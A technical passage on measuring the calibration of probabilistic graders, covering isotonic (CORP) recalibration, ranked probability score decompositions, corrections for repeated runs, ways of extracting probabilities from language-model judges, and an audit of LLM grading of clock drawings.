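Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid choosing bins by assuming only that the true frequency never falls as the stated probability rises. Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting curve of this kind, and the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm computes it:

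1. Sort the items by stated probability and put each in its own group, with its outcome (0 or 1) as the group's value.
2. Find two neighbouring groups where the lower forecast has the higher value, merge them, and give the merged group the average of its outcomes.
3. Repeat until the values never fall from left to right.

The table applies this to eight incidents at the cut between "minor" and "serious". An outcome of 1 means the reference grade was "minor" or lower.

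| Stated probability | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After one merge | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After two merges | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Final values | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |

The final values are the recalibrated forecast in Siegert's shortcut. The average penalty is 0.198 for the stated probabilities, 0.146 for the final values and 0.250 for the base rate of one half. Miscalibration (reliability) is therefore 0.198 − 0.146 = 0.052, discrimination (resolution) is 0.250 − 0.146 = 0.104, and uncertainty is 0.250.

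Dimitriadis and colleagues call their method CORP, for "consistent, optimally binned, reproducible" and the pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) algorithm it uses. Plotting the algorithm's final values against the stated probabilities gives the CORP reliability diagram, in which the flat stretches are the algorithm's bins. No other nondecreasing curve gets a better score on the same data under any proper score, so neither miscalibration nor discrimination can be negative. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) extends the method beyond forecasts of yes-or-no events.

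CORP gives the same terms as grouping by threshold when the observed frequencies already rise with the forecasts, as they do for A, B, C and D at every threshold. The terms differ for a grader that ranks incidents in reverse. If A's two distributions were swapped, CORP would give it a discrimination of 0 instead of 0.135 and add the loss to miscalibration. This is reasonable for anyone who uses the probabilities as stated.

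For the Niamey forecasts, the main forecasting system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the base rate's 0.244. A statistically corrected version scored better, at 0.232. The correction lost some information, lowering discrimination from 0.044 to 0.030, but it lowered miscalibration by more, from 0.066 to 0.018. To compare many forecasters, *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers: The triptych* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) plots discrimination against miscalibration, with parallel lines that mark equal scores.

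CORP reduces small-sample bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose grader D's probabilities varied slightly and at random from incident to incident, so that no two were the same. The true miscalibration would be practically 0, but on 100 incidents CORP's estimate would average about 0.028, and an estimate from 20 equal bins would average about 0.108. The isotonic fit is as noisy here as a fit with about 5.2 bins (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100).

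Charpentier and Fernandes Machado recommend fitting the recalibration curve on separate data, or cross-fitting, in which each part of the sample is recalibrated with a curve fitted to the other parts. They then average the gap between the stated and recalibrated forecasts (the squared gap, for the RPS). Either method prevents the curve from fitting the noise in the test items, but the curve itself is still noisy. If we fitted A's two groups on 50 incidents and tested on 50 others, the average squared gap would be about 0.017 instead of its true value of 0. Subtracting the recalibrated score from the original score on the test items would give about −0.017. On average, the true value lies halfway between the two estimates, so both are worth reporting.

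### Whole distributions or separate thresholds

Fitting a separate curve at each threshold can produce impossible probabilities. Suppose a grader gives two incidents the same probability of "minor or lower", but gives the first a higher probability of "none". The first turns out to be "none" and the second "critical". At the lowest threshold, the fit gives the first incident a probability of 1. At the next threshold, the grader's probabilities are equal, so the fit gives both incidents 0.5. The first incident then has a fitted probability of 1 for "none" but only 0.5 for "minor or lower", which implies a probability of −0.5 for "minor".

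Arnold and colleagues compared ways around this for the continuous RPS, which treats every possible value of a quantity such as rainfall as a threshold. They wanted the terms to add up exactly and never be negative, and uncertainty to depend only on the outcomes. A forecaster who always gives the same forecast should get a resolution of 0, and the method shouldn't automatically give a reliability of 0 when all the forecasts differ. The last two columns of the table show each method's reliability estimate for one-day rain forecasts in Frankfurt (total score 0.75) and for wine quality forecasts (total score 0.35).

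| Method | Main weakness | Rain | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group identical distributions | Useless if all forecasts differ | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Hersbach's method for ensembles | Resolution can be negative | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Fit each threshold separately | Probabilities may be impossible | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Fit each quantile separately | Quantiles may be in the wrong order | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Isotonic fit to whole distributions | Needs forecasts that can be ordered | 0.34 | 0.07 |

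Arnold and colleagues prefer their own method, an isotonic fit applied to whole distributions. It requires the recalibrated distributions to keep the order of the original ones. One distribution is lower than another if its cumulative probability is at least as high at every threshold. Many pairs can't be ordered this way. In the five-grade example from the first section, one of the grader's reports was (0, 0.05, 0.90, 0.05, 0) and a vaguer one was (0.05, 0.20, 0.40, 0.25, 0.10). The vaguer report has more probability at both ends, so neither distribution is lower. When few pairs can be ordered, the method fits almost every outcome exactly and becomes as useless as grouping identical distributions.

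The choice of method matters a lot for rain, where the estimates range from 0.08 to 0.75. It matters less for wine, where the isotonic fit gave 0.072 and the separate thresholds gave 0.068. Wine has only ten quality levels and is closer to a grading scale. For a grader with four or five grades, separate thresholds are a sensible default because each curve shows where the probabilities are wrong. However, they can miss faults that appear only in the whole distribution, and their reliability estimate is never higher than that of the whole-distribution fit.

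### Graders that answer several times

Some graders give only a grade, so evaluators run them M times on each item and use the shares of the answers as probabilities. Weather centres do something similar with ensembles, which are sets of simulations with slightly different starting conditions. Even if the runs are independent, a few of them give only a rough estimate of the grader's distribution. At each threshold, the estimate varies around F with variance F(1 − F)/M, and this variance adds to the squared gap:

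expected RPS with M runs = RPS with unlimited runs + average of Σₖ Fₖ(1 − Fₖ)/M

If the grader is reliable, the average of Σₖ Fₖ(1 − Fₖ) equals its RPS, so the score is multiplied by 1 + 1/M. ECMWF gives the same factor for reliable ensembles. Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008) connect the results of four earlier papers on this effect and derive general expressions for the RPS and its continuous version.

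| Runs per incident | A's RPS | A's skill | B's RPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.810 | −0.50 | 0.640 |
| 2 | 0.608 | −0.13 | 0.577 |
| 3 | 0.540 | 0 | 0.556 |
| 5 | 0.486 | 0.10 | 0.539 |
| 10 | 0.446 | 0.18 | 0.527 |
| Unlimited | 0.405 | 0.25 | 0.514 |

With five runs, A loses more than half of its skill, and with three it does no better than predicting the base rates. The overconfident grader B loses less because its answers vary less, so it beats A with only one or two runs. Using few runs also makes a calibrated grader look overconfident. In A's low group, all five runs give "none" for about one incident in thirteen. The estimated probability of "none" is then 1, but only 60 percent of these incidents are "none".

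To estimate the score with unlimited runs, we subtract a correction from each item's RPS, using the cumulative shares F̂ from its runs:

corrected RPS = RPS − Σₖ F̂ₖ(1 − F̂ₖ)/(M − 1)

Suppose five runs give "minor" twice, "serious" twice and "critical" once, and the reference grade is "serious". The cumulative shares are 0, 0.4 and 0.8, so the RPS is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. Subtracting the correction, (0.24 + 0.16)/4 = 0.10, gives a corrected score of 0.10. Corrected scores can be negative for single items, so only the average over items is meaningful. The correction requires at least two independent runs.

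Another approach adjusts the baseline instead of the score. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson) describes a reference forecast made of M random draws from the base rates. With five draws, its RPS is 0.648 and A's skill returns to 0.25. But B's skill becomes 0.17 instead of 0.05, because this adjustment is exact only for reliable graders. Correcting the score itself works for both graders. If the grader will also use five runs in practice, the uncorrected score is the relevant one, because users will receive the noisy probabilities.

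### A procedure for a few hundred labels

1. Take the base rates from separate labelled items from the same source, which keeps the Brier skill score proper, as Jolliffe and Stephenson point out. Base rates computed on the test items also have a small unfair advantage: on 100 incidents like those in the example, their expected RPS is 0.535 instead of 0.540.
2. Compute the average RPS of the grader and of the base rates, in total and at each threshold. If the probabilities come from repeated runs, report the number of runs and both the corrected and uncorrected scores.
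3. Draw a CORP reliability curve for each threshold and report miscalibration and discrimination. Next to each curve, show how many items are on either side of the threshold. With 300 incidents and a 10 percent base rate, only about 30 are critical, so the top curve will be rough.
4. Find out how much miscalibration chance alone would produce. To do this, draw an artificial reference grade for every item from the grader's own distribution, repeat the analysis, and do this a thousand times. Dimitriadis and colleagues use the same idea to draw "consistency bands", which show where the curve of a calibrated forecaster would usually lie.
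5. Compute bootstrap intervals for the RPS and for differences between graders. If several answers share a prompt, resample whole prompts with all their answers, and score all graders on the same resampled items.

Step 5 matters because answers to the same prompt tend to share errors. Suppose 300 answers come from 60 prompts, five each, and the score differences of two answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. The 300 answers then give only about as much information as 100 independent ones. The consistency bands assume independent answers, so they are too narrow for such data. Bootstrap intervals for miscalibration are also misleading, because resampling adds a second round of noise that pushes the estimates up. The simulation in step 4 is a better test of whether miscalibration is real.

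The next table shows how precisely independent labels can measure differences between the example graders, with the base rates treated as known.

| Comparison | Difference in RPS | 95% margin, 100 labels | 95% margin, 300 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against base rates | 0.135 | ±0.072 | ±0.042 |
| A against B | 0.109 | ±0.061 | ±0.035 |
| B against base rates | 0.026 | ±0.126 | ±0.073 |

A hundred labels are enough to show that A beats both B and the base rates. Confirming that B is slightly better than the base rates would take about 2,400.

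## How are probabilities obtained from a language model judge, and are they calibrated?

The scores and estimates so far take the grader's probabilities as given, but we first have to get them from the model. We can read them from the model's output layer, count its answers over repeated runs, combine prompts or models, ask the model for a number, or predict them from its internal activations. These methods can give very different probabilities for the same verdict. Most studies have tested them on right-or-wrong verdicts, such as which of two answers is better, and most have found overconfidence.

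### Reading the grade tokens

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. When the judge is about to write its grade, we can look up the tokens for the permitted grades and rescale their probabilities to sum to one. For a yes-or-no verdict, Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, use

p(yes) = P(yes tokens) / (P(yes tokens) + P(no tokens))

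Each group has to include every token that stands for its answer, since "Yes" and "YES" are different tokens. On a ten-point scale, the first token of "10" can also be the same as the token for "1", because some models split numbers into single digits.

The rescaling can also go wrong. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) notes that tokens other than grades receive some probability too, so the raw grade probabilities don't sum to one. It rescales them with the softmax function, which exponentiates each input and divides by the sum of the results. This works on logits, the raw values from which the model computes its probabilities, but the formula as printed applies softmax to the probabilities themselves. On a five-point scale, that would turn complete certainty of one grade into a probability of 0.40.

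Many providers don't release token probabilities. According to *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026), Anthropic offered none for any Claude model in March 2026, and OpenAI hid them for its reasoning models when users enabled reasoning. Later that year, Do Rosario and Atef requested token probabilities for GPT-6 Astra and received an error message (*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, 2026).

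### Why written reasoning produces near-certainty

Judges often write an explanation before the grade, and the explanation usually determines the grade. If a judge has just written that a broken arm meets the definition of "serious", the grade token that follows is almost certain to be "serious". The probability of that token then reflects how clearly the explanation leads to the grade rather than how likely the grade is to be right.

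The law of total probability shows where the doubt has gone. If r stands for one of the explanations the judge might write, then

P(grade | item) = Σ P(r | item) × P(grade | item, r), summed over all r

Reading the grade token after one explanation gives only the last factor, for one r. If that factor is always close to 1, all the uncertainty is in the first factor, and we can measure it only by having the judge write several explanations. If grader A reasoned first and each explanation led to a single grade, the token probabilities from one run would be no better than the single grades in the previous section, where A's ranked probability score (RPS) rose from 0.405 to 0.810.

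*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) measured this effect. Its judges compare a claim with evidence, write their reasoning in a separate field, and then choose "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "insufficient". Across 279 responses from the open model gpt-oss-120b, the chosen verdict had a median probability of 1.000 and a minimum of 0.99998. Yet the judge was often wrong. It marked 57 of the 147 claims with conflicting evidence as supported or refuted, and "conflicting" was not among the twenty most likely tokens in any of those 57 cases.

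A model can omit an alternative even when it has the information to choose it. *Cherry-pick Override* asked two other judges, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence pointed both ways. GPT-5.6 Terra recognized that it did in 29 of the 44 cases where it had taken one side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45.

Qi and colleagues found similar saturation in GPT-4.1-mini when it wrote its analysis and verdict in a structured format. On three public datasets, at least 99.4 percent of the verdict probabilities were above 0.999. They then tested whether the remaining differences helped distinguish correct verdicts from wrong ones, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, so random confidence would give 0.5.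 It depends only on the order of the confidence values, so it is related to resolution but does not measure reliability.

The AUROC was 0.52 and 0.51 on two sets of factual claims and 0.37 on news summaries. Because 0.37 is well below 0.5, the probabilities did carry some information about the summaries, and ranking the less confident verdicts as more likely to be correct would have given an AUROC of 0.63. This is evidence against Qi and colleagues' conclusion that recalibration could not recover any signal from these values. On seven checks from an internal system at the job site Indeed, the same model's token probabilities had AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.995, so their usefulness depends heavily on the task.

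One remedy is to ask for the grade without an explanation. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that the standard deviation of GPT-4o's grades on RewardBench, on a nine-point scale, averaged about 0.3 levels with an explanation and about 0.8 without one. Ranking answers by the mean of their grade distributions was also more accurate without explanations in 30 of 40 comparisons. GPT-4o and the three small models in that study are now old, and the result may not hold for judges that gain more from reasoning. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that removing explanations made most judges less consistent. On hard comparisons, weaker models such as Qwen3-30B became much less stable, while DeepSeek-V3 remained as stable or became more so.

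### Repeated runs, other prompts and other models

Counting the grades over several runs shows uncertainty that a single explanation hides, and it doesn't require access to token probabilities. Using few runs adds the noise described in the previous section. The share of runs that give each grade also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. Suppose a grader gives the grade tokens the probabilities (0.60, 0.30, 0.10, 0), as A does for its low group. Runs at a temperature of 1 reproduce these shares. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling, which gives about (0.78, 0.20, 0.02, 0). The grader would then look overconfident only because of the temperature setting.

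Even with the right temperature and unlimited runs, the share of runs that give each answer shows only how often the judge repeats itself. A judge that makes the same mistake every time gives that mistake a probability of 1. Repeating runs on one system can also miss variation between systems. *Cherry-pick Override* ran gpt-oss-120b on two hosting services with the same prompts and the randomness switched off, and the verdicts matched on only 78 percent of the claims.

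Changing the prompt can reveal errors that repeating it does not. Suppose a judge always gives the first answer a 0.9 probability of being better. Repeated runs in the same order would keep giving 0.9, but averaging over both orders gives 0.5. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) averages the two orders in this way and converts the result into a measure of uncertainty. This measure did better than standard confidence measures on both calibration and discrimination.

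An overall calibration figure can hide a judge's biases. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) treats a preference for the first answer, for longer answers or for answers from the judge's own model family as miscalibration within a group of items. If a judge overstates the first answer's chances by 0.2 when that answer is longer and understates them by 0.2 when it is shorter, the errors can cancel and the judge can appear calibrated overall.

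Using several different models does little to correct faults that they share. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this with Jev, a commercial "decision model" that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of seven datasets with ordered grades and checked how GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had answered. Of the other models' 252 verdicts, 96 percent matched Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50 percent expected if the errors had been independent. Agreement among the four models is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among four independent judges.

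Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, write that judges differ in reliability and that their comparison probabilities can contradict one another, so a plain average gives too much weight to poor judges. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) evaluates combinations of judges on four pairwise benchmarks with the log score, the Brier score and the expected calibration error (ECE). It describes the log and Brier scores as direct measures of calibration quality, although they also reward resolution.

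### Asking for a number

The simplest method is to ask the judge how likely its verdict is to be right. This works with every provider, but the number is generated text and may reflect how people usually express confidence.

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* tested stated confidence on JudgeBench, whose 350 pairs each contain a correct answer and a subtly wrong one. Its 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are now mostly of historical interest. ECE ranged from 0.12 for Qwen3-235B, which was right on 77 percent of the pairs, to 0.74 for Mistral-Nemo, which was right on 20 percent. (A coin would be right on half, which suggests that the study counted ties or unusable answers as errors.)

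These ECE figures mostly reflect accuracy, even though ECE measures only miscalibration. If a judge is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding ECE to accuracy gives its average confidence. Otherwise, the sum is an upper limit on average confidence. For 13 of the 14 models, the sum is between 0.82 and 0.95. The models seem to have stated roughly the same high confidence however often they were right, so the less accurate ones had a larger ECE.

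The study also tried ten repeated runs and token probabilities, and the best method depended on the model. For GPT-4o, stated confidence had the lowest ECE, at 0.39, compared with 0.47 for repeated runs and 0.45 for token probabilities. For Mistral-Nemo, stated confidence had the highest ECE, at 0.74, compared with 0.69 for repeated runs and 0.65 for token probabilities.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked the judge for the probability that answer A is better than answer B. The table compares the judge's replies with token probabilities on 490 pairs. For each probability range, it shows the average probability given to A, followed by how often A was better according to the reference labels.

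| Range | Stated probability: average, observed | Token probability: average, observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.17, 0.12 | 0.03, 0.31 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.29, 0.41 | 0.31, 0.57 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.43, 0.53 | 0.50, 0.38 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69, 0.46 | 0.69, 0.36 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.88, 0.76 | 0.98, 0.61 |

The average gap is 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. This average measures only reliability and weights every range equally. Most of the token probabilities fell in the two outer ranges, where the gaps are large, so weighting by the number of pairs would probably increase their average gap. The stated probabilities also separated the pairs better at the extremes. With stated probabilities, A was better in 12 percent of the pairs in the lowest range and 76 percent in the highest, compared with 31 and 61 percent with token probabilities.

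The judge in this comparison answered with just "A" or "B", and its token probabilities were still miscalibrated, so removing the explanation is not enough to calibrate them. Landesberg suggests that a model asked for a probability has to consider its uncertainty, while a model asked for a letter commits to one. The stated probabilities were also far from perfectly calibrated. When they were between 0.6 and 0.8, A was better less than half the time. The test used only one set of pairs.

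For newer models, the best evidence on stated confidence comes from question answering. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each, and asked for an answer and the probability that it was correct. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, at 0.367. (Brier's original formula would double these figures.) Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25 percent would give an expected score of 0.1875, and five models did worse.

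The paper treats the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but the score mixes reliability with resolution and also depends on how many answers are right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7 percent of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7 percent every time, its Brier score would have been 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143. Its actual score was 28 percent lower, which is a skill of 0.28. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question had almost the same Brier score, 0.105, but answered only 70.5 percent correctly. Measured against a constant forecast of 70.5 percent, the volunteer's skill was 0.50, so the volunteer had more useful information about which answers were wrong.

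More reasoning did not seem to hurt stated confidence as it hurts token probabilities. GPT-5's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort, although getting more answers right would also have improved the score. Some models still defaulted to conventional numbers. For example, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite nearly always stated either about 25 percent or at least 80 percent. These results do not come from grading tasks, where a judge may be unsure how to apply the rubric as well as what the facts are.

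### Probes on internal activations

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They may contain information about likely errors even when the model gives its verdict token a probability near 1. A probe is a small statistical model that uses these activations to predict whether the verdict is correct. It requires labelled verdicts to learn from and access to the activations, which most commercial judges don't provide.

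*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) compares linear probes trained to minimize the Brier score with three other methods on the same judges. "Consistency" uses the share of ten runs that agree with a verdict as the confidence in that verdict. "Majority" takes the most common verdict in the ten runs and uses its share as the confidence. The table shows ECE averaged over six judges from the Llama and Qwen families, with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

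| Dataset | Stated confidence | Consistency | Majority | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, right or wrong answers | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| PPE, human preferences | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| JudgeBench | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| RewardBench | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

The probes were trained on other items from the two PPE datasets, so only JudgeBench and RewardBench test them on unfamiliar datasets. They did best on JudgeBench and worst on RewardBench, where the judges are usually right. An overconfident judge has a lower ECE when it is right more often. If its confidence is always 0.95, its ECE is 0.35 when it is right 60 percent of the time but only 0.02 when it is right 93 percent. The probes had learned from harder data to give lower probabilities, which made them underconfident on RewardBench.

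The comparison also favours the probes, because they were trained on thousands of correct labels and the other methods had none. Part of their advantage may come from the labels rather than the activations. A fairer test would first use the same labels to adjust the stated confidence.

Both of the study's metrics, ECE and the Kuiper statistic, measure only reliability. The Kuiper statistic adds up the gaps between outcome and confidence, from the lowest confidence to the highest, and takes the range of the running total. The study gives more weight to high confidence. The two metrics sometimes disagree. For GPT-OSS-20B on JudgeBench, the probe did better than majority voting on the Kuiper statistic (0.060 against 0.074) but worse on ECE (0.126 against 0.100).

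Gulati and Wunder tested only how well scores rank solutions, not the reliability of the probabilities. They had three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters judge solutions to mathematics problems, then ranked the solutions by either the yes-or-no token probability or a probe. Reviewing the 5 percent of solutions with the lowest scores would catch 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points more of the errors with the probe than with the token probability, depending on the model and dataset. The probes ranked errors less well when trained on one dataset and tested on the other, but numerical precision and the output length limit also changed.

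Qi and colleagues estimate probabilities from the judge's written analysis, which requires no access to the model's internals. They measure features such as how many steps of the analysis support the final verdict and whether its quotations appear in the source, then fit a logistic regression to labelled verdicts. For GPT-5.4-mini, which gave no token probabilities while reasoning, this produced an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.02 and 0.12 on six checks. The highest ECE was on a check where the judge was right 99.6 percent of the time. Nearly all of that error must be underconfidence, rather than overconfidence as the paper claims, because a judge that is wrong on only 0.4 percent of items can have at most 0.004 of its ECE from overconfidence.

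### Models built to return probabilities

Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer, so it doesn't have to be extracted from text. Do Rosario and Atef, who work for the AI company CustomGPT.ai, gave the decision model Jev 495 claims and asked whether a document supported each one. Human annotators had marked 60 percent of the claims as supported. Jev's Brier score was 0.153. The paper compares this with a constant forecast of 0.5, which scores 0.250. A constant forecast of 0.60, the base rate, is a better baseline and scores 0.240. Jev's score is 36 percent lower than that, a Brier skill score of 0.36.

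Jev's ECE, here computed from the probability that a claim is supported, was 0.099. On the reliability curve, Jev gave one group of claims an average probability of 0.05 of being supported, but 29 percent of them were. It slightly overstated the probability of support between 0.92 and 0.98.

Jev's probability that a claim is supported separated supported from unsupported claims with an AUROC of 0.87. Its confidence in its own verdicts, taken from the same probabilities, separated correct from wrong verdicts with an AUROC of only 0.72. The first figure includes credit for separating a confident yes from a confident no, which doesn't help anyone find Jev's mistakes.

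Jev's log score was 1.13 (using natural logarithms), and 62 percent of it came from ten claims on which Jev reported complete certainty in a wrong answer, and so a probability of zero for the correct one. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, so a reported zero can be anything below 0.005. Replacing the zeros with values of about 0.005 cuts the log score to 0.54 without changing Jev's answers.

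Rao and Callison-Burch measured Jev's calibration on two datasets with yes-or-no criteria, one of chemistry answers and one of chatbot replies about health. Its ECE was 0.06 to 0.10, and its AUROC for telling met from unmet criteria was 0.80 to 0.86. Decider, a similar open-weights model from Perplexity, had an ECE of 0.08 on the chemistry answers and 0.15 on the health replies, where it was overconfident at both ends of the probability range. The language model judges in the study returned only verdicts and explanations, so the study could compare them with the decision models on accuracy but not on calibration.

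On the seven datasets with ordered grades, Rao and Callison-Burch tested only whether confidence was higher for correct grades than for incorrect ones. Jev's AUROC was 0.57 to 0.70 on six of the datasets and 0.49, no better than chance, on the seventh, which consists of essays by language learners. Decider's was 0.60 to 0.78 on the same six and 0.52 on the essays. In these figures, a grade that is off by one level counts as just as wrong as one that is off by three.

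## What errors do language models make on severity and quality scales?

Several studies from 2026 examine the size and direction of language model graders' errors. Most collected single grades instead of probabilities, so they provide only limited evidence about calibration.

### Clock drawings and the ends of the scale

In the clock-drawing test, a patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a clinician grades the drawing from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). A low grade can be a sign of cognitive impairment. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had four language models grade 597 drawings from a US survey of older people. The sample had 100 drawings for each grade from 1 to 5 and 97 for grade 0.

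GPT-5 did best of the four, with a mean absolute error (MAE) of 0.67 levels and a within-one accuracy of 92 percent. An image classifier trained on drawings from the same survey had a lower MAE (0.52) but almost the same within-one accuracy (91 percent).

GPT-5's errors were concentrated at the ends of the scale. It gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings with a reference grade of 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 drawings with a reference grade of 5. It correctly graded only 35 percent of the 0s and 22 percent of the 5s. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly graded just 3 of the 100 drawings with a reference grade of 5. GPT-5 showed the same pattern on a second set of drawings, from Thai patients. Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models intrinsically tend to avoid extreme grades.

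Two changes to the prompt had opposite effects on GPT-5's accuracy. Adding thirty graded example drawings, five for each grade, lowered its MAE to 0.56. It then recognized 52 percent of the 5s, but still only 41 percent of the 0s. Removing all medical terms, in case these made the model cautious, raised its MAE to 0.82, and it recognized only 5 percent of the 5s.

### Why a reliable grader also looks compressed

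All of these percentages group the drawings by reference grade. When the reference grade is 0 or 5, a wrong grade can only be closer to the middle of the scale, so any grader that makes mistakes at the ends will seem to pull grades inward.

The same thing happens with probabilities, even perfectly reliable ones. If we number the four severity grades from 1 (none) to 4 (critical), the mean of grader A's distribution is 1.5 for the low group and 2.75 for the high group.

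| Reference grade | Incidents in low group | Incidents in high group | A's average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 36 | 4 | 1.63 |
| 2 (minor) | 18 | 12 | 2.00 |
| 3 (serious) | 6 | 14 | 2.38 |
| 4 (critical) | 0 | 10 | 2.75 |

Grader A's mean forecasts match the reference grades on average when we group incidents by forecast. Incidents with a mean forecast of 1.5 have an average reference grade of 1.5, and those with a mean forecast of 2.75 have an average of 2.75. If we group incidents by reference grade instead, A appears to overrate harmless incidents and underrate critical ones by more than a level. The critical ones appear underrated because A can't tell the ten critical incidents from the other 30 in the high group, so it gives all 40 the same forecast.

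A's average forecast rises by only 0.375 for each level of the reference grade. We can work out this slope for any grader whose mean forecasts match the average reference grades:

slope = variance of the mean forecasts / variance of the reference grades = 1 − (mean squared error / variance of the reference grades)

A slope of 1 would require perfect forecasts. A lower slope is evidence of bias only if it differs from the slope that a reliable grader with the same error would have.

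In one of the audit's main comparisons, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5's slope was 0.049 lower than the image classifier's and took this as a sign of compression. The root mean squared errors were 0.95 for GPT-5 and 0.87 for the classifier, and the reference grades had a variance of 2.90. Two reliable graders with these errors would have slopes that differ by (0.95² − 0.87²)/2.90, or 0.050. GPT-5's larger errors are therefore enough to explain the difference, although this doesn't prove that its grades are unbiased.

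### Grouping the drawings by GPT-5's grade

To look for bias, we need to know the reference grades of the drawings that GPT-5 gave a particular grade. The audit's confusion matrices show this by counting the drawings with each combination of GPT-5 grade and reference grade.

GPT-5 gave a 5 to 22 drawings with a reference grade of 5 and to 26 with a reference grade of 4, so at most 46 percent (22 of 48) of its 5s were correct. This suggests that its top grade hardly separates 5s from 4s, which is a lack of resolution at the highest threshold. Zhang and colleagues argue that GPT-5 fails to give the best drawings a 5 because of a scoring habit, not a limit of perception, since it can evidently give a 5. But if GPT-5 could recognize the best drawings and only gave 5s too rarely, most of the 5s it did give should have been correct.

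At the low end, by contrast, GPT-5 gave a 0 to 34 drawings with a reference grade of 0 and to only two with a reference grade of 1. Its 0s were probably almost always right, but it gave a 1 to most of the other drawings whose reference grade was 0. This pattern fits a misplaced threshold between 0 and 1. In the graded response model that Choi and colleagues use, each threshold has its own position, so a judge can separate two grades well and still put the threshold between them in the wrong place.

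Some compression probably remains in the 1s and 4s after regrouping. GPT-5 gave a 4 to 60 drawings with a reference grade of 5, so its 4s were too low on average unless it also gave a 4 to at least 60 drawings with a reference grade of 3 (a 2 would count double). Similarly, its 1s were too high on average unless they included at least 57 drawings with a reference grade of 2. Both exceptions are unlikely, because Zhang and colleagues describe the errors on 2s and 3s as smaller and more evenly split between too high and too low.

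The prompt experiments also suggest that missing information isn't the only cause of the errors. GPT-5 recognized between 5 and 52 percent of the 5s when given the same drawings with different prompts, so its threshold for a 5 clearly depends on the prompt.

Grouping by forecast has its own drawback, because the result depends on the mix of items. If true 5s were three times as common as true 4s, up to 72 percent of GPT-5's 5s would be correct, instead of 46 percent. A balanced sample is useful for measuring how well a grader recognizes each grade, but a clinic can't use it to decide how far to trust a 5.

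### Strict and lenient models

The clock audit treats grades of 3 or lower as a sign of impairment, and also reports how well each model separates them from grades of 4 and 5. We can use these figures to calculate how often each model's verdict was right. In the sample, 66 percent of the drawings had a reference grade of 3 or lower.

| Grader | Share graded 3 or lower | Correct when it gave 3 or lower | Correct when it gave 4 or 5 |
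|---|---|---|---|
| Trained image classifier | 66% | 92% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 90% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83% | 78% | 88% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 87% | 73% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 73% | 93% |

GPT-5 flagged about the right share of drawings, but the other three language models flagged far too many. Their main error at this threshold is being too strict, rather than avoiding the ends of the scale. On this sample, a clinic that replaced GPT-5 with the newer GPT-5.4 would have flagged 83 percent of drawings instead of 65 percent.

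These comparisons show bias in the single grades, but the probabilities behind those grades may be unbiased. Grader A's probabilities are exactly right, yet its most probable grade is "none" for 60 incidents, while the panel gave "none" to only 40. The models in the audit returned only a score, so the audit can't show whether their probabilities were biased too.

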